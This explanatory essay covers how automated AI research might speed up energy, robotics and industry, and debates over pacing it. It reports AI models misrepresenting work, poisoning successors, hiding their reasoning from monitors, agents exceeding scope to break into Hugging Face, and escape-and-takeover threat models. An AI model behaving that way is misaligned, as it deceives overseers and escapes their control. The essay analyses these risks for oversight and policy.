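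Besides control, a fusion power plant would need walls that survive years of bombardment by fast neutrons, and no existing machine produces enough neutrons of the right energy to test them properly. AI could propose thousands of alloys, but engineers would have to build a neutron source, or a fusion plant, to find out which ones last.

Only one machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, has released more energy from fusion than it put into the fuel (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). It uses lasers instead of magnets. In its first success in 2022, the lasers drew about 100 times as much energy from the grid as the fusion released, so it was far from being a power plant.

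Shankland works for Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which expects its SPARC tokamak in Massachusetts to be next. SPARC was about 80% complete in August 2026, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026). In 2025 the company was aiming for net energy in 2027 and for a power plant in Virginia, called ARC, in the early 2030s. It raised another $1 billion this summer, the largest fusion funding round since its own in 2021, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026). It also has a detailed plan for ARC, and in June it announced five peer-reviewed papers on the plant's physics (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). But SPARC will not generate electricity, and Trabish reports that experts disagree about how soon fusion could become a business.

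Helion, another American company, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, although it had never produced net energy. ITER, a much larger international tokamak in France, is scheduled to start research in 2034 and to use its full fusion fuel in 2039. Its partners originally hoped to start in about 2016. Some of the delay came from cracked cooling pipes and large steel sections that did not fit together accurately, problems that faster scientific thinking would not have prevented.

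### If design became ten times faster

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new kind of reactor takes five years to design, three to license and seven to build. The first one opens after 15 years. If AI cuts the design time to six months and changes nothing else, it opens after 10.5 years, so the whole process is only about 1.4 times as fast.

AI could do more by designing a reactor that is easier to build. If factories made most of the parts and workers could assemble them in half the time, construction would take 3.5 years and the reactor would open after seven years, about half the original time. Capable robots might shorten construction further. But the first reactor of a new kind usually takes longer than planned, and its designers and regulators can't know how well it works until it has run for a while.

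One reactor also makes little difference to the world's energy supply, or even to the power shortage that limits AI. Supplying about a quarter of the world's electricity would take roughly 1,000 large reactors. Suppose builders finish one in the first year and then double their output every year, which is much faster growth than the nuclear industry has ever sustained. Their total would reach 1,000 in the tenth year. That would be 24 years after design work began under the original schedule, or 19.5 years if design were ten times faster and construction took just as long.

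## How soon would capable robots follow?

Robots could shorten some of those years of construction by supplying more labor. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic think robotics "might quickly follow" full recursive self-improvement, with robots becoming more useful and cheaper in much the same way. They don't explain why, and add that self-improving AI would not by itself immediately change industrial production.

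A robot that can do a person's job needs control software, data about the physical world and a body. An automated AI laboratory could improve the software as fast as it improves its other models. But some of the data has to come from real objects, and factories have to build the bodies.

### What robots can do in late 2026

In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for turning images and instructions into movements. The model has already worked in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Humanoid robots took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model tracked the whole job while another moved the arms and hands.

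The robots succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind did not say how many attempts they made or whether they kept up with the line. If the 96% applies to each bracket, all ten brackets in a container would be right only 66% of the time (0.96^10), and someone would have to correct the rest. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robots, said that a few weeks of post-training brought large gains and that performance fell only slightly on the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

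A robot's success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. Google DeepMind's previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Its success rate with a dustpan was 32%.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of models controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Models practised each of ten household and factory tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code they had written. They then made ten scored attempts at each task, in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts,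 and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 of its attempts at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal. The other models also walked to their goal every time. At the other six tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts. In 90 attempts, the models together put five dishes in the dishwasher. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

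The same model has also done fairly well with real two-armed robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks 30 times each, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of the attempts. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 19.6% two months earlier. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such benchmarks into one index and finds that the best system's capability rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. The gain is smaller than it sounds because the index measures the odds of beating an older robot model called π0. Those odds are now 104 to 1, up from at most about 11.5 to 1 three months earlier, which means the chance of winning rose from about 92% to 99%.

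A simpler measure also shows a sharp acceleration. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months, after rising eight percentage points in the previous year. Playground, whose business is evaluating robot models, still describes robots as slow and most real-robot tasks as unsolved.

Two language models top Playground's index, ahead of every model designed specifically for robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and got a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge on the fifth try. This is the best evidence for Favaro and Clark's expectation, because it suggests that robots get better when general AI does.

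Language models still have trouble with fast movement. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that they mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but did much better when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that slow thinking and internet connections cause long delays between commands. A robot that has to catch a falling glass will therefore probably need a small, fast model on board, even if a larger one plans its work.

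### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have one of the longest records of any robots that work among the public. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Its cars give more than half a million rides a week.

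Yet in November California barred those cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

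A fleet can be much safer than people on average and still mishandle an unusual scene. Because Waymo's cars share their software, one fault can force all of them off the freeway, although one update can repair them all. Google started the project in 2009, so it has taken 17 years to get this far, and the cars only have to drive. Better AI should shorten development for other robots, but a robot that cares for an elderly person would face far stranger situations than a closed lane.

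### Learning about the physical world

Robots usually learn a task from demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that a person steers the robot through the task hundreds of times, and developers then train a model on the recordings. If 300 demonstrations take two minutes each, a task takes ten hours, and one person could cover 1,000 tasks in about five working years. That is a small cost for a company, but homes and building sites present far more variety than any list of 1,000 tasks.

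The same roboticist had drawn up a list of tasks he thought were too hard for current methods, and robots were doing them within months. He had expected spreading peanut butter or putting a key in a lock to require a sense of touch, but cameras and more demonstrations were enough.

Simulation can replace some demonstrations by using compute to give robots practice. If 4,000 simulated robots practise at normal speed, together they gain about 11 years of experience in a day. An automated AI laboratory could write better simulators and run more simulations as its compute grew. But cloth, food and liquids are hard to simulate accurately, and someone has to measure how the real materials behave.

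Robots can also learn from each other. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that skills learned on one kind of robot body could transfer to another. If 100,000 robots each worked ten hours a day, they would record a million hours of experience daily, though much of it would be repetitive. But few companies will buy robots before they are useful, so it is difficult to get that many into use. Language models that can do some jobs with almost no robot data may help get the first robots into use.

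### Building the bodies

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. To make 10 million a year, they would have to increase output 625-fold, which takes

log₂(10,000,000 / 16,000) = 9.3 doublings

or a little under five years at that pace. The date depends heavily on the doubling time.

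| Output doubles every | First year above 500,000 | First year above 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2028 | 2030 |
| 10 months | 2030 | 2033 |
| 12 months | 2030 | 2035 |

Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month figure because it is measured from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. They give more weight to four-legged robots, which already inspect and guard industrial sites. Output of these robots doubles every ten months. Growth can also slow considerably as a market matures. Output of robotic arms, at about 570,000 a year, takes around eight years to double.

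Even 10 million humanoids would not replace much of the world's labour. A robot that ran 20 hours a day, seven days a week, would work as many hours as three and a half people. If robots worked as fast as people, 10 million of them could do the work of 35 million people, or about 1% of the world's workers.

The table's 500,000 is roughly the number of humanoids that could be built with today's supply of *reducers*, precise sets of gears that trade speed for force. Motors spin fast but with little force, so a robot needs a reducer at each major joint, and a humanoid uses 20 to 40. The 500,000 assumes that robot makers get the world's entire supply of the scarcest types, which other industries also need. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful by comparison.

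Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and manufacturers already plan to expand. Denain and Rivière think output could rise fourfold by 2030 without a surge in demand, and 10- to 30-fold with one. More dexterous hands would worsen the shortage. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (the parts that produce movement) in each hand, and if other companies copied this, each robot could need three times as many reducers. But warehouse and light factory work may not require such hands, and better software has sometimes made up for simple grippers.

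Factories also take time to build or convert. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced trial cars eight months after work began on the site, but a comparable project in the West usually takes more than two years. Converting an existing American car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people design and run the factories. A superhuman AI might do better by finding designs that use fewer scarce parts, but it would still have to wait for the first new factories to open.

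Wartime production supports this range. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. But the country could convert car factories to make planes, whereas it took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

### The industrial explosion

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help build more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) focuses on this feedback and describes three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year. Much later, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. This last stage is by far the most speculative.

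*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also estimates a doubling time of about a year, using data on American industry. The estimate assumes that labour is free, according to Forethought's interview with Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (*how fast is post agi growth*).

The doubling time depends on how much new capacity factories produce each year and how long that capacity takes to build and set up. If factories worth $100 billion make $70 billion of new factories and equipment a year, and the additions start producing at once, their total value doubles in about a year. If each addition takes a year to build and set up, the total doubles in about 19 months. With a two-year delay, which is common for new factories in the West, it still doubles in two years.

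The assumption of full automation matters more, because if robots could do only nine-tenths of the work in mining, shipping and manufacturing, people would still have to do the rest, and the number of people would not double every year. Wartime growth is also a poor guide here, because aircraft makers could draw workers and metal from the rest of the economy, while an entire economy has no such outside supply.

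Binder does not consider scarce raw materials a hard barrier, and that seems right for the first tens of millions of robots. Suppose the motors in a humanoid contain 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets. Ten million humanoids would need 30,000 tonnes, perhaps a tenth to a seventh of what the world now makes in a year. A billion would need 3 million tonnes, more than ten years' output. New mines often take over a decade to open, and China, which makes most of these magnets, restricted their export in 2025. Engineers can build motors without rare earths, but such motors are usually heavier or less efficient.

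A one-year doubling time is therefore a better estimate of what a mature robot economy could do than of growth in the years just after AI research is automated. In those years there would be too few robots to do much of the building, so the pace would still depend on human workers.

### Laboratories, building sites and chip factories

Capable robots could use laboratory equipment designed for people, so researchers would not have to build a special automated system for each kind of experiment. The robots could also clear jams at night, which graduate students now have to get up to do, but samples would still need just as much time in the furnace.

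Construction could change more. Denain and Rivière estimate that the 20 factories for 10 million humanoids would take about 40,000 construction workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run. Robots could do a growing share of that work, including at night and in places where companies struggle to hire. They would help less with permits or the poor planning that delays many Western projects.

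A silicon wafer takes around three months to go through all the steps in a chip factory. General-purpose robots would hardly shorten that, because machines already carry the wafers from one step to the next. Robots could help more by building the factory, assembling its equipment and producing the materials, which are the slow parts of the chip production loop.

This makes robotics the link between better software and physical growth. An automated AI laboratory could multiply its researchers by improving its code, but the workforce that builds its data centres and chip factories can grow only as fast as companies can recruit and train people. With capable robots, that workforce could grow as fast as factories could make them. The robot workforce would start small. Half a million humanoids, working 20 hours a day at human speed, could do the work of 1.75 million people, about a fifth of the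 American construction workforce.

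## What would people still do, and could they slow it down?

If AI systems did all the research and robots did much of the building, people would still have to decide whether to trust the results. Favaro and Clark expect most human effort to go into the oversight, validation and verification of a "virtual lab" run by AI. Suppose an AI system proposes a way to train its successor with less compute. In the usual engineering sense, *verification* means checking that the method saves as much compute as the system reported, and *validation* means checking that the new model does what people want. *Oversight* means watching the AI systems at work and being able to stop them.

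A laboratory that needed no human researchers could still have people approve each new model. But if research had to wait for their approval, people would again limit its pace.

### When checking becomes the slowest step

Code review at Anthropic is an early sign of this. It became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code would need eight hours to give eight times as much code the same attention. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. Favaro and Clark report that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it would have missed the other two-thirds.

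Research results would be harder to keep up with than code. Suppose a developer ran 20 million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues think could be possible, and each wrote one report a day. If the roughly 10,000 people at the frontier laboratories each read 20 reports a day, together they would read 1% of the total.

Once human checks take up most of each cycle, more chips would make little difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation takes 90 days of computing and 30 days of human checks. Ten times the compute would cut the cycle from 120 days to 39, but another tenfold increase would cut it only to 31.

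People could check a sample of the work, or use automatic checks where they exist. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, even one that people don't understand. But nobody knows how to write "this model will behave as we intend" as a theorem. The remaining option is to let AI systems check each other, but Chan and colleagues say that doing this reliably is an unsolved problem.

As people do less of the research, they could also lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems, Chan and colleagues warn. Favaro and Clark quote an Anthropic employee who said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

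Unlike a chip shortage, human checks are a limit that developers can choose to remove. A company that waits 30 days for approval falls behind one that doesn't, so the checks may not last unless competitors accept them too.

### How flaws could pass between generations

In an automated laboratory, each model would help train its successor by choosing training data, writing practice tasks and grading the successor's answers. Suppose a model gives slightly higher marks to reports that sound confident. Its successor would learn to overstate its results, and might then grade overstated reports even more leniently.

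Whether such a flaw grows depends on how much of it each generation passes on. Suppose a model misrepresents its work in one task in 1,000. If the rate rises by half with each generation, it will reach almost 6% after ten generations. If each generation instead cuts the rate by a third, it will fall to about one task in 58,000 after ten generations. New flaws will probably keep appearing, though. If each generation cut the existing rate by a third but added new misrepresentation in one task in 1,000, the rate would settle at three in 1,000.

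Some evidence already suggests that mistakes in training can cause bad behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that flawed ones appear to have contributed to some recent incidents. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned system could also deliberately "poison" the development of its successors, which would be harder to detect than a mistake because the system would have a reason to hide it.

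Correction is possible for the same reason. A well-behaved model that does research better than people might find faults in its successor that people would miss. Favaro and Clark think models might discover new solutions to alignment, or be wise enough to stop development if they found none. The Claude agents that studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one are a hopeful but limited example.

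To find out which is happening, a laboratory could give a small model a known flaw, let it help train several generations of successors, and measure the flaw in each one. People would have to design the tests and keep the models from seeing them. A small model might not behave like a frontier one, but the experiment would at least show whether ordinary training tends to amplify flaws or remove them.

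Laboratories need to plant faults and measure what share the auditors catch, as well as count the faults they find. If auditors caught half of the faults in one generation and only a tenth in the next, a drop from ten faults found to five would mean that the true number had risen from 20 to 50.

That share may be falling. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Favaro and Clark concede that people might never manage to build the tools they would need to determine which trend they are on.

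### Three dangers

Chan and colleagues describe three ways in which an intelligence explosion could make advanced AI more dangerous. The first is that capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. In their example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, though organisations may still be slow to install fixes.

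The second danger is loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation exceeded their intended scope and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that current systems sometimes get past the limits people set, but we can't tell from one incident whether the problem is growing. Chan and colleagues fear that more capable systems could keep running outside their developers' computers and act against human interests. In the most extreme case, they consider human extinction possible.

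The third is the erosion of checks on power. Courts, rival companies and other countries cannot restrain someone who can vastly outthink them. A fast loop would also make a small lead more valuable. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A country that expected a rival to gain such a lead might attack first. In the longer run, a government that had automated its work would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize or keep power.

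Chan and colleagues also give reasons things might go better. If AI became superhuman in only a few fields at first, people would have more time to prepare. AI could speed up safety research as well as capabilities research. This would help most if safety research sped up at least as much, which is uncertain because its results are often harder to check. If AI spread to many companies and countries, that could also preserve checks on power, but it would put dangerous capabilities in more hands.

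### A waiting period or a cap on compute

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After finishing a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. People would have that time to test the model.

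Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for accelerated research. It has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and it also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time such measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
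|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement. All of these estimates are very uncertain. The delays are probably short because a laboratory can keep using its previous AI while it waits, so it loses only the advantage of the new one.

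Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate, and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If six more generations separated the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

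A waiting period also needs a definition of "much more capable". A developer might release many small improvements, none of them large enough to trigger the wait. The rule could still be useful if it guaranteed testers time with each major model.

If compute sets the pace, capping the compute that companies use for capabilities research would be a more direct approach, and Lifland favours it. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) show why this is difficult. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but that would also limit safety research. Any exemption for safety gives companies a reason to relabel capabilities research as safety research. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than count some capabilities research as harmless.

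Better software would also weaken a cap on compute. Halving a fully automated laboratory's compute would roughly halve its research effort, but if software efficiency kept tripling every year, the laboratory would recover that loss in less than eight months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to have a lasting effect.

### Limits based on perplexity

A limit on capability would avoid that problem, because it would apply no matter how a developer reached that capability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree on a series of limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. Pachocki suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their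 models well enough.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but raised three objections, which 凤凰网 summarises. One is that perplexity does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

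The measure is also easy to game, since a developer could change its training in ways that worsen the number without weakening the model. Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time below a limit to find better training methods, and might then leap ahead as soon as the limit rose.

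Mowshowitz points out that companies divide text into tokens differently and use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. He also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. This may be the most serious problem, because a limit is only useful if people know roughly where the danger starts.

These objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but OpenAI proposed using it alongside other measurements. Kaplan's alternative does too, so the two companies are closer than their argument suggests. Kaplan would add measurements of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

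### A verified pause or a legal ban

Favaro and Clark think the world should have the option of a temporary pause, and expect Anthropic would join one if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If only one company stopped, another would take the lead, so laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

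Checking that everyone had stopped would be hard. A data centre that uses as much power as a city is easy to find, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Favaro and Clark note that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer who cheated could gain the lead. Countries have verified arms-control treaties, but building the necessary systems and trust took decades.

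Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can make it safely. Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI sped up medicine. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If that failed, he thinks the United States should resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. If it takes months, American companies could slow down and still stay ahead. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so only an agreement that includes China would be enough.

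In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A broad definition could cover systems that people already use, as the headline suggests. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

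Even a ban on recursive self-improvement would be hard to define. Amodei notes that AI companies have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips' calculations more efficient. A law against all such work would ban ordinary engineering, while a law against development with no human involvement might let a company comply by employing one person to approve everything. An American ban also wouldn't stop developers in other countries.

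### Who would benefit from the rules?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that large companies are asking for rules that protect them from competitors. The charge is most plausible for mandatory audits and risk assessments, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would mainly slow the leading companies and help others catch up.

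In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also quotes Amodei saying that states should generally remain free to pass stricter laws and that following the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking only protection would probably ask for the opposite, but Anthropic would still gain if the final law happened to suit its own methods.

Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse the rules too, since a badly designed law could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. They suggest that companies report standard measurements of automated research to governments and independent auditors. That would make favouritism easier to spot, and regulators would not have to rely on the companies' own account of how fast the loop was running.
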